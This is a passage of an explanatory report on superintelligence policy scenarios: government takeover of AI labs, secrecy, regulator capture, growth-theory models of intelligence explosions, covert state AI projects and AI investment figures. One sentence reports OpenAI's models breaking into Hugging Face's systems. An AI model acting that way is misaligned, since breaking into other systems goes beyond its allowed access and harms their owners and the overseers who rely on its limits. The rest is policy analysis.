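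The report behind the TIME article on Chinese espionage is *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the American consultancy Gladstone AI. They interviewed intelligence and special forces veterans, data-centre specialists and staff of AI companies. They conclude that a superintelligence project would need data centres built from the start to resist spies and saboteurs, because such protection is hard to add later. According to TIME, one possible attack would cost about $20,000 and could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year.

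The project would also need parts that China could not delay or tamper with, staff vetted by the government, ways to contain the AI, and checks to prevent one person from controlling it.

These requirements make a sudden takeover less attractive. Secure data centres take years to build, so a president who started a national project during a six-month takeoff would have to use companies' existing data centres. Strict vetting could exclude many foreign researchers. If the government relaxed these requirements to save time, its project would have much the same weaknesses as the private ones.

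### Who would know about it

A national project would be difficult to hide from China, which has satellites and spies, but much easier to hide from Americans. People would still see the data centres, but the government could classify what the models were able to do, how it was using them and any safety problems.

American law allows such secrecy. The Pentagon runs special access programmes, which have tighter restrictions than ordinary classified work. For the most sensitive ones, the defence secretary can limit reports to the chair and the senior minority member of each defence committee. Other members of Congress would vote on a budget without knowing what some of the money was for. Similarly, when Congress funded the Manhattan Project, only a handful of congressional leaders knew its purpose.

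A national project would also remove several ways outsiders now learn about companies' models. Employees who spoke to reporters about classified work could go to prison, so they would have to take their concerns to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee. California would probably stop receiving summaries of internal risks, because states generally cannot regulate federal operations. The government would also be supervising itself. In the European exercises, public backing for FlowGPT's developer made officials reluctant to act, and a government that ran the project would have even more to lose by admitting a mistake.

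### The takeover missing from *AI 2040*

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* pointed out that the scenario considers many policies but not a US government takeover of the AI companies. In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 election and the candidates try out increasingly dramatic ideas. The reader thought that the simplest idea would win such a contest, and that taking over unpopular companies is simpler than negotiating with China. The US once banned alcohol, which was at least as drastic. The reader also doubted that a government frightened enough to make a deal with China would leave superintelligence in private hands.

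*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers a critic at Google DeepMind who had called the plan de facto nationalisation. It says that the companies remain private under the plan and that the president can already "hijack a company" with the Defense Production Act. The second claim overstates what the Act clearly allows. The response also argues that publishing all AI research would make companies harder to bully, because the public could see whether a company the government punished was more dangerous than its rivals. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he wants leading AI companies in several countries, since a government that had all of them on its territory could nationalise them and put one man in charge of every powerful AI.

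These are good reasons to avoid a takeover, but the reader asked how likely one is. The political conditions that would make Plan A possible, with AI as the main election issue and a president ready to take drastic action, would also make a takeover more likely. The scenario is meant to test whether the plan would hold up under political pressure, so leaving out a takeover is a significant gap.

*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on Alexander's blog, concedes a related risk that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power, such as its ban on new open-weight models. The same government could leave out the requirement to publish algorithms, which is meant to spread power.

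### A negotiated slowdown

Supporters of a deal expect governments to want one once they see how much they could lose. The country that is behind has the most reason to sign, and the leading country may sign too if it fears losing control of its own AI. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Kokotajlo raised his probability for Plan A from 15 to 18 percent and cut his probability for an unrestrained race from 30 to 20 percent.

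He also told Lawfare that he somewhat regrets that the US in the story does little at home before it reaches a deal with China. He now thinks domestic rules would be easier to pass and would make a deal more likely, because there is demand for them whatever China does.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political transformation the policy needs. The objection matters less if the scenario is meant to test whether a deal could work once two governments wanted it.

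Even then, they would need a way to settle disagreements. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators don't, so the president and Xi Jinping bargain and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban on both sides. A critic objected that countries were unlikely to agree to let a rival destroy their data centres without a less drastic procedure for handling disputes. The AI Futures Project replied that it had debated how much structure to propose and would welcome a better design, but that even its loose arrangement would be better than none.

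The two governments had made no such deal by December 2026. The closest thing to a negotiated slowdown was the US government's reported request that companies pause research on breaking encryption. The request covered one narrow field and did not involve China.

### The regulator in *AI 2040*

Under Plan A, an American regulator, coordinating with its Chinese counterpart, bans the most obviously dangerous research practices. Chip factories, their customers and data centres are registered and inspected, a system that Alexander's blog compares to the rules for medicines such as Xanax. Outsiders can check the regulator's decisions against the research that companies have to publish, and the authors suggest that courts might step in if the regulator did its job badly.

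Regulators often fail because the industry captures them, so that they serve the companies they are supposed to supervise. Officials may hope for a job at one of those companies or depend on them for information. Kokotajlo's main remedy is publication, which would let independent researchers notice if the regulator ignored a dangerous experiment or punished only companies it disliked.

Publication would make favouritism harder to hide, but it would not force the regulator to act on what outsiders noticed. Outsiders could not check everything, because most training data would stay in a database that only AIs could fully audit. AI companies would also fight the requirement to publish. In the comments on the reply to Krier, one of the plan's authors says Plan A could work with weaker transparency. Weaker transparency would make the plan easier to adopt but remove much of its protection against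 capture.

Other proposals try to prevent capture through rules on funding and staffing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* recommends that AI companies not fund the writing of standards, though they could fund shared testing tools. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would start with government examiners and add private ones only once the market for private examiners could resist capture. Either idea could be combined with Plan A's publication rule.

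The regulator would also need people who understand frontier AI. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* attributes the shortage of such people in government to slow hiring, low pay and jobs with little prestige. Most federal salaries are capped at just under $200,000, far below what leading AI researchers earn. Under Plan A, outside experts reading the published research would give the regulator some free help, but its own staff would still have to decide which warnings were right. Many players in RAND's exercises also noted that AI talent is concentrated in private companies and thought the government might have to rely on those companies.

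The third common problem is slow procedure. An American agency usually has to propose a rule, collect public comments, answer them and defend the result in court. A major rule often takes more than a year, and a six-month takeoff would be over by then. The June letter to Anthropic had the opposite problem, because the company got no hearing. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a compromise that would let officials act immediately against an imminent threat and have a court promptly review the decision.

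Plan A would make slow procedure less dangerous by spreading the development of superintelligence over ten years, but only after the deal had taken effect. The regulator would have to hire its staff, write its first rules and win its first lawsuits while AI was still advancing at full speed.

### What voters say

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll published in October 2026, found that 64 percent of Americans held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 percent said AI was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared five surveys, and in all of them more Americans were negative than positive about AI.

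Those answers don't show what people want the government to do. Somebody who thinks AI is moving too fast may be worried about jobs, children or electricity bills, and may never have considered a treaty with China. The Quinnipiac figure also combines people who are very concerned with those who are only somewhat concerned. People can express concern in a poll without giving anything up, but a real slowdown might mean losing useful products or some of the value of a pension fund.

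Politicians also pay attention to how much an issue affects people's votes. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election, but notes that it did not appear in Gallup's latest poll on the country's most important issues. Large majorities can wait a long time for a law when the issue decides few votes. For years, more than 80 percent of Americans have supported background checks on all gun sales, but Congress has not required them.

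The companies, by contrast, care about little else, and forecasts of enormous profits give them reason to spend heavily on politics. According to *AI's economic reckoning*, Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, warned fellow Democrats that "we absolutely cannot let the AI money silence us." The party was also divided. Its senior House member on energy issues called for a freeze on building data centres, while moderates such as Josh Gottheimer wanted to keep building to stay ahead of China. Many senior Democrats privately preferred to wait until the next Congress to publish a frontier AI bill, when they expected to control the House and would not have to bargain as a minority.

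## Economic theory of how fast AI could improve

The harm from a slow political response depends on how fast AI improves once it does AI research itself. Similar feedback loops already exist. Better computer chips run better tools for designing chips, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out, and chip progress has been fast but not runaway. Growth theory, the branch of economics that studies the sources of technological progress, gives a condition for when a feedback loop would produce runaway progress.

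### The growth equation

Let S be the efficiency of AI software, or how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of compute. Let R be the research input, such as the number of researchers. Most recent models use a version of an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of S = k × R^λ × S^(−β)

The constant k only sets the units of time. The exponent λ, between 0 and 1, captures researchers getting in each other's way, for instance by duplicating work. With λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make software improve about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β captures ideas getting harder to find. With β = 0.5, each doubling of software efficiency slows a fixed staff's progress by a factor of about 1.4. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed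 ever more research effort to keep growing steadily.

Growth stays steady when extra research input exactly offsets the rising difficulty. Software efficiency then doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research input, and this ratio is called r, the returns to research. Economists can estimate r from a period of steady growth by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input.

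Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. R is then proportional to S, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of S = k × S^(λ − β)

(with a different constant k). If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and each improvement speeds up the next. If r is below 1, progress slows down even though AI does all the work.

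In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that this equation describes a growing number of AI researchers who never become smarter, which he calls a "labour explosion". Since AI could also improve its own intelligence, he regards the equation as something of a lower bound.

### Two cases

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2. Each doubling of S raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.1, so the next doubling takes 0.93 times as long. The doubling times form a geometric series with a finite sum:

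1 + 0.933 + 0.933² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.933) ≈ 15

All the doublings together, however many there are, take no more than about 15 times as long as the first. If instead λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, then r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 1.07 times as long as the last, so the total time grows without limit.

Software can't become infinitely efficient. In a 2025 Forethought model, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden assumed that its efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten (about 20 to 53 doublings) after AI took over AI research. The table gives the total time as a multiple of the time the first doubling takes.

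| Doublings | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 | 10 | 14 |
| 20 | 11 | 20 | 42 |
| 53 | 14.5 | 53 | 535 |

If the first doubling took three months, 20 doublings would take a little under three years with r = 1.2 and more than ten years with r = 0.8. The two cases would be much harder to tell apart at the beginning. Each doubling would take only 7 percent less time than the previous one with r = 1.2, or 7 percent more with r = 0.8, and both changes are smaller than the error in current measurements of software progress. A government could therefore be a year or more into a takeoff before it knew which case applied.

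### Estimates of r

Several groups have estimated r from the history of software. Forethought published a range by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson and the estimate in Davidson and Houlden's model. Ege Erdil and colleagues, then at Epoch AI, studied computer chess. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published estimates with Epoch AI for language models and computer vision. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares these results with a new estimate of r for the cost of running language models.

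| Estimate | Software studied | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

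Most of these ranges include 1, so they don't settle the question. The estimates differ partly because they come from different fields, and chess programs may be a poor guide to language models. A bigger problem is that researchers disagree about how fast AI software is improving.

Tadepalli's own figure shows how much this matters. It assumes that research input grew about 2.4-fold a year, which is how fast the leading companies added staff after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and it pools four estimates of efficiency growth. Using each of the four alone would give very different values of r:

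| What the estimate measures | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running a model that reaches a fixed science score | 3.2× | 1.36 |
| Compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level | 2.7× | 1.15 |
| Compute needed for a fixed score in image recognition | 2.5× | 1.07 |
| Only those training improvements that help equally at any scale | 1.1× | 0.10 |

The last row comes from an experiment by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. The team accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of about 2,700 came from changes that help more as compute grows, leaving a factor of 2.6 for everything else. If most algorithmic progress depends on companies building ever bigger models, it might largely stop if the stock of chips were fixed.

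That conclusion may be too pessimistic. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies may have found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up and had little reason to look for others. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent.

Measurements of research input are also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues count compute as well as staff, assume that both roughly triple every year, and compare that with a threefold yearly gain in software, which gives an r of 1. They also cite a newer estimate that all kinds of software improvement together produce a tenfold gain each year, which would make r about 2.1 with the same inputs. But inputs may also be growing faster now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown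 a hundredfold in six months, so counting human staff leaves out a good deal of the research.

### When AI does only part of the research

The simple equation assumes that AI already does all the research and that many weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli thinks the second assumption is implausible, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

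In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks, and AI can do only some of them. Two conditions have to hold for an explosion. The cost of running AI has to fall fast enough, or there will be too few AIs doing research. AI also has to learn new tasks fast enough, or the people doing the remaining tasks will slow the research down.

For the second condition, Tadepalli uses METR's data on the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the mix of short and long tasks in METR's tests, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research work that still needs people. This gives returns of 3.45, well above the required 1, though the 95 percent interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

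The cost of running AI is the tighter constraint, with returns of 1.07. Both conditions held in 49 percent of simulations that varied the inputs over their plausible ranges, though Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability. The finding that running costs are the tighter constraint is more robust, holding in 80 percent of the simulations. Learning how fast those costs fall would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning all the other inputs together.

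Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, to ask how much each gain in capability must help research for the loop to sustain itself. Historically, raising a model's score by one point has taken roughly 15 percent more effective compute. If r is 1, getting that 15 percent from better software takes about 15 percent more research effort, so each point must make research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point raised research productivity by 9 percent between February 2025 and spring 2026, even when they accept the high speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported. They think the figure has been rising, so the estimate doesn't rule out an acceleration soon.

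They also show how acceleration could be temporary. Suppose that training involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. The spurt of progress would then end unless AI also learned to improve the other process. Similarly, AI might get much better at work that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, without getting much better at the work that matters most to the wider economy.

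### Compute as a second input

Researchers need chips for experiments as well as ideas. To include them, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, make research input depend on research compute K and the amount of labour L, human or AI:

R = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The number γ is the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace compute. If σ is high, researchers who are short of chips can make up for it by thinking harder about which experiments to run. If σ is 0, every piece of research needs a fixed amount of both labour and compute.

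The table shows how research input changes if compute stays fixed while the number of AI researchers grows. K, L and R all start at 1, and γ is 0.5.

| AI researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times as many | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times as many | 2.00 | 32 | 266 |

With σ = 0.5, even an infinite number of AI researchers could only double the research input. If λ is 0.6, software would then improve at most 1.5 times as fast as before. Ideas also get harder to find. With β = 0.5, every fourfold gain in efficiency halves the growth rate, so the acceleration dies out, even though the same λ and β produced an explosion when compute was not a constraint.

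If σ is above 1, growth accelerates when λ is larger than β, as before. If σ is exactly 1, λ × (1 − γ) has to be larger than β. In the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the weight of compute would have to be below one-sixth. If σ is below 1, growth can accelerate indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find over time, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Much depends on σ, which Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how much more compute per employee the companies used as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They estimated σ at 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute.

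They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-full-size experiments a company could run, because such experiments need more and more chips as frontier models grow. This gave a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and a σ of 0 would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

The same 27 observations support opposite conclusions about whether compute can replace staff, depending on how its price is measured. The price of a single calculation fell sharply relative to wages, and companies bought much more compute, as they would if it could replace staff. But the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages, and companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if they couldn't do without it.

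These data are particularly weak, though better data might not have settled the question. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute on experiments as on final training runs that year (cited by Cunningham and colleagues). Assuming the wrong ratio doesn't matter if the true ratio was constant, but Whitfill and Wu say that if it changed a lot, the estimate based on full-size experiments could be badly wrong.

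An intelligence explosion probably depends most on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If AI became better than people at predicting from a small test what would work at full scale, the same chips would support many more useful experiments. This skill is part of "research taste" in the AI Futures Model. With the parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of its modellers, improving taste is enough to cause an explosion in 38 percent of simulations. Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, one of the main reasons to expect a slowdown, and better-than-human taste, one of the main reasons to expect an explosion.

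Some evidence suggests that AI agents doing research still run out of useful ideas quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors could keep going at about $2,500 for each further 1 percent improvement.

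### The time it takes to build the next model

An equation with smooth growth also leaves out the time each trip around the loop takes. Ord compares AI research to a microphone too close to a loudspeaker. The sound gets louder in steps because it takes time to travel from the speaker to the microphone. Those steps are too short to hear, but each step in AI research may last months because developers have to train a new model before it can help build the next one.

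Ord calls this delay the generation time and proves that capability can't become infinite in a finite time unless the delay shrinks towards zero. Such a short delay seems highly unlikely for anything that involves training runs, let alone chip factories. In the case with r = 1.2, if the first doubling took three months, then after about 16 doublings each one would take less than a month. If training a new model still took a month at that point, progress would have to come in larger jumps between models.

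Even if each new generation of models takes a fixed time to develop, progress can be faster than exponential if each model brings a bigger improvement than the one before. Some feedback loops are also much shorter than a full training run, because AI can adjust an existing model or improve the software around it, which may take days.

### Investment and the wider economy

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed number of chips, which is reasonable for a takeoff that lasts months. Over several years, profits from AI would pay for more chips. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) presents an early model that includes this growth. It estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. According to AI Futures Project, the model divides AI software and hardware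 research into many tasks and lets AI take over more of them as effective compute grows.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) connects a similar account of AI development to a model of the whole economy. It has three parts:

1. Investment pays for chips and for research that makes hardware and software more efficient. Together they determine effective compute.
2. Some of the effective compute goes to training, and more training allows AI to do more kinds of work. The rest runs "digital workers" who do that work.
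3. Digital workers, people, machinery and natural resources produce the economy's output. Part of the output goes back into AI, and the cycle repeats.

In simulations with the GATE model, investment in compute can exceed 10 percent of world GDP, about 50 times its level when the model came out. Economic growth during automation is 2 to 20 times the usual rate of about 3 percent a year. At the highest rate, 60 percent a year, the world economy would double in about 18 months. Even with modest returns to research, the world accumulates enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

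These results follow fairly directly from the assumptions. The model assumes that enough compute can automate every task, and that AI without a body can replace people in all of them, including plumbing and nursing. In the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), a single benevolent planner makes all investment decisions to maximise people's consumption over time. By default, this planner knows in advance that the investment will pay off. Users can add uncertainty, which would probably make investment more cautious, or have the planner undervalue research that benefits everyone.

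With the default settings, the model's planner immediately puts 20 percent of world output into AI, nearly $20 trillion a year. That is about 20 times what the world is spending on data centres in 2026, and Epoch AI calls the prediction unrealistic. But the model leaves out progress in other technologies, which would make growth faster. Epoch AI recommends using the model to understand how its parts interact and advises against relying on the exact numbers.

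The model's planner builds factories and data centres while AI still produces very little, because full automation would be so valuable. Real investors may reason the same way, so heavy spending shows what they expect but is only weak evidence that they are right.

### Chips, factories and robots

More chips matter even if software can't sustain an explosion by itself. Suppose again that AI does all the research and can replace compute easily, but r is below 1. Research input grows with both the number of chips and the efficiency of software, so in the long run:

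growth of software = r × (growth of chips + growth of software)

Solving this gives a software growth rate of r/(1 − r) times the growth rate of chips. With r = 0.5, each doubling of chips brings one doubling of software efficiency. With r = 0.8, it brings four doublings. Software then amplifies hardware growth, and the speed of factory construction determines how fast AI improves.

Cunningham and colleagues combine the software loop with the economic loop. In the economic loop, better AI raises income, which pays for more chips and data, and these lead to better AI. Progress accelerates if the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1, so it can accelerate even if neither loop is strong enough alone. The economic loop can operate within a single company whose revenue pays for more chips, as is already happening.

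AI could also speed up chip development. Ord describes computer scientist Ray Solomonoff's simple 1985 version of this idea. Suppose AI does the research that doubles the speed of chips, and the first doubling takes two years. AI running on the new chips would need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so speed would become infinite after four years. In reality, chip research has needed more and more people and money, and factories would still need time to start producing each new generation even if AI designed it faster.

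A more physical loop would involve robots that build factories, which produce chips and more robots. If the whole system could copy itself every year, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten years, but it would only quadruple if each copy took five years. Nobody knows which is closer. AI Futures Project would like others to study the doubling time of robots and to build a full model of what it calls the industrial explosion. The loop includes mines, power stations and construction sites, and it can double no faster than the part that is hardest to expand, unless engineers find a way around that part.

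The industrial loop is nearly useless to a covert project, because chip factories are hard to hide. If software improvement depends heavily on new chips, covert projects are less dangerous and governments have more time to notice a takeoff.

### Ten times less research compute

The AI Futures Project estimates, from simulations with a model of this kind, that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an intelligence explosion six times slower (80 percent interval 3.5 to 8).

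A simplified version of the calculation shows why the slowdown is large but less than tenfold. A tenfold cut affects both the research that improves software and the training runs that turn better software into a better model. Suppose research effort falls by a factor F, probably less than 10 because researchers can choose their experiments more carefully. Let N be the overall slowdown, compared at the same level of capability.

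The smaller project trains on a tenth of the compute, so it needs better software to reach the same capability. For it to progress N times more slowly, its software has to be 10/N times as efficient as the larger project's was at that level. But better software also means that the next ideas are harder to find, by a factor of (10/N)^β. Therefore:

N = F × (10/N)^β, which gives N = (F × 10^β)^(1/(1 + β))

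The slowdown is F if β is close to 0 and approaches 10 if β is very large. For example, F = 4 and β = 0.8 give a slowdown of 6.

The modellers estimated the effect of experiment compute by polling AI researchers, so the figure depends partly on opinion. In their simulations, with their other best guesses unchanged, the slowdown stayed between about 5 and 6 whether the cut came early or late in AI's development. They are most uncertain about the current speed of software progress, which the estimates of r also disagree about. The method may slightly overestimate the smaller project's progress, because it assumes the project never has to start training a model from scratch.

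### A project with 200 times less

The hidden project in *AI 2040* has about 200 times less compute than all legal AI research combined, which is equivalent to log₁₀ 200 ≈ 2.3 tenfold cuts. If each tenfold cut made the project 6 times slower, it would be 6^2.3 ≈ 60 times slower overall. The table applies the same rule to projects of other sizes.

| Compute compared with the larger effort | Slowdown | Range |
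|---|---|---|
| 10 times less | 6 | 3.5 to 8 |
| 30 times less | 14 | 6 to 22 |
| 67 times less (the team's median hoard) | 26 | 10 to 45 |
| 200 times less | 60 | 18 to 120 |

On these figures, the hidden project would need 60 years to do what all legal AI research does in one year. The earlier figure of 14 years, based on the gap with a single leading company, is probably a better guide to when the project might finish, because the legal companies duplicate much of each other's work.

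The longer estimate is also fragile because it extrapolates from a guess about one tenfold cut to a 200-fold cut, which is equivalent to more than two tenfold cuts in a row. The high end of the range is 2.3 times the low end for a tenfold cut, but almost 7 times the low end for a 200-fold cut. There is also little reason to expect each tenfold cut to have the same effect. If labour is a poor substitute for compute, chips become a tighter constraint as they get scarcer, and the second cut could slow research nearly tenfold. But a team that knew it would never have many chips would look for methods that suit small training runs, which might make the second cut less harmful than the first.

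The calculation also assumes that the project's compute stays constant for decades, although chips would fail in that time and the state might secretly add new ones. A result of 60 years is therefore best taken to mean that the project would be unlikely to succeed through its own research before something else changed.

### What leaked algorithms are worth

The most likely change is that the project gets better software from outside. In the extreme case, every improvement leaks immediately and works as well on the hidden chips as on the legal ones, so the project's software is always as good as everyone else's. The project would still have 200 times less effective compute for training, but it would not fall further behind. According to Forethought, effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that pace, a 200-fold gap is only 2.3 years of progress.

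Leaks are unlikely to give a hidden project every algorithmic improvement, but a few large ones would help it a great deal. Epoch AI measures an algorithm by how much extra compute a developer would need to get the same result without it. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that frontier companies regularly find improvements worth a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and once in a while 10. With two leaked improvements worth a factor of 10 each and one worth a factor of 2, the hidden project could train as capable a model as a project with 200 times as many chips could without them.

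The project would still be short of compute for experiments. As Whitfill and Wu point out, better algorithms don't increase the number of full-size experiments a company can run, because they improve the experiments and the frontier model equally. Leaks would help the project catch up with known methods more than discover new ones.

How much a small project could catch up using leaked methods depends on whether those methods work with fewer chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an algorithm helps only as much as the available training compute allows. If future progress is like that, most leaks would be of little use to a small project. Gundlach's results suggest that much of past progress has depended on scale.

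The hidden project in *AI 2040* is small by the standards of 2029, but its 500,000 chips could together repeat the training of GPT-5 in about two days, based on Parshall's figure for the speed of an H100. Any method that works at the scale of 2025's leading models would therefore work for the project. Only methods that need much larger training runs would be out of its reach, and regulators can't be sure that companies will find many of those.

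## What investment, productivity and forecasts show

Growth theory doesn't settle how fast AI will progress, but companies are already investing heavily in it. In November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about double that of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). About 93 percent came from data centres. This revenue comes from chips Nvidia has already sold, so it is firmer evidence of investment than announcements of future projects.

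A few large companies do much of the buying. The five largest cloud companies made about $380 billion of capital investments in 2025, according to *Brief #13*, a Windfall Trust newsletter on AI economics. The newsletter gives projections of $755 billion for 2026 and $1.09 trillion for 2027. The 2027 figure would be about 19 percent of all private fixed investment in the US.

### What the spending implies

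Jessica Wachter of the Wharton School and Jonathan Wachter used these figures to work out how large a productivity gain the companies must expect. In their model, companies keep building data centres until one more would bring no extra profit. Suppose a dollar of equipment has to earn 10 cents a year to be worth buying. If AI makes existing equipment 170 percent more productive, it earns 27 cents, and companies build more until the extra capacity has pushed the return back down to 10. The Wachters apply this reasoning in reverse, inferring from the amount of building that companies expect a productivity boom of about 170 percent in the AI sector.

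In their moderate scenario, that sector grows from roughly 3 to 8 percent of the economy and adds about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030. The most extreme scenario adds 58 points, but only if two further booms occur, in 2029 and 2030. The Wachters assume a 50 percent chance of a boom in each of those years, on top of what the spending implies.

The 170 percent is an estimate of what companies believe, and it holds only if they invest as the model assumes. Windfall Trust points out that companies in a winner-takes-all race may build more than will pay off, which would make the estimate too high. The estimate could be too low if a chip shortage is limiting their investment. Investors can also be right about a technology but wrong about its returns. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid far more optical fibre than their customers needed, and many went bankrupt even though internet traffic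 kept growing.

### How customers pay for compute

Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026, which gave outsiders a detailed look at a frontier company's finances. Its revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year, up about 1,200 percent on the same period of 2025, according to press reports quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). Its $104 billion net loss was mostly an accounting effect of the company's rising value. The operating loss in the first half of the year was $693 million.

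Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Customers have therefore paid for most of what it does so far. When a better model brings in more revenue, the company can buy more compute and train the next one. Its plan also relies on "closing the loop", its term for using its AI to improve its AI. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

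Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. It was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 that Todd covers.

Much of the compute has yet to be paid for. Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of it, about 12 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. PitchBook (2026) calculates that the company's $965 billion valuation requires revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. To reach that, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by 50 to 60 percent a year. It grew by about 45 percent in the third quarter alone, so growth could slow considerably and still meet the target, but it would have to stay fast for several more years.

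### How a hidden project would pay

A secret state project has no customers, so the government has to fund it from its own budget or divert money from something else. A large country could afford that. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an Nvidia H100 chip, the 500,000 H100-equivalents in the *AI 2040* story would cost roughly $16 billion. That is less than two weeks of Nvidia's data-centre sales, or about 6 percent of China's official defence budget of some $250 billion a year. Half a gigawatt of electricity would cost about $350 million a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the state replaced the chips every five years, the project would cost $3 billion to $4 billion a year, plus buildings and staff.

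The state would also give up income. In 2025 an H100 typically rented for about $2 an hour, so 500,000 of them could have brought in almost $9 billion a year.

A bigger handicap for a hidden project is that success doesn't bring in money. A company with a better model sells more and buys more chips, while a hidden project gets only what officials allocate, however good its model is. If open companies doubled their compute every year and the hidden project's stayed the same, a 30-fold gap in compute would become nearly 1,000-fold in five years. Officials impressed by the results might increase the budget, but the project would then make more purchases that somebody could notice.

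Even governments that openly build AI computers look for commercial partners. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes nine supercomputers that the US Department of Energy plans to build with public and private money. The largest, Solstice, will have 100,000 Nvidia chips. Even if each chip has the computing power of two H100s, the hidden project in *AI 2040* would be more than twice as large as Solstice, and no company could openly share its cost.

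Inspectors could look for suspicious finances as well as hardware. A cloud company with many chips but few customers would be suspicious, as would an unexplained rise in a ministry's budget. But many governments keep military spending secret, so such signs would seldom be proof. Nobody has tested how well financial checks would work against a covert AI project.

A company that hides a model from its own government has none of these difficulties, because customers of its older models pay for the research. Once its shares are listed, it must publish quarterly accounts, which show its spending but not what its best model can do.

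### How much faster research has become

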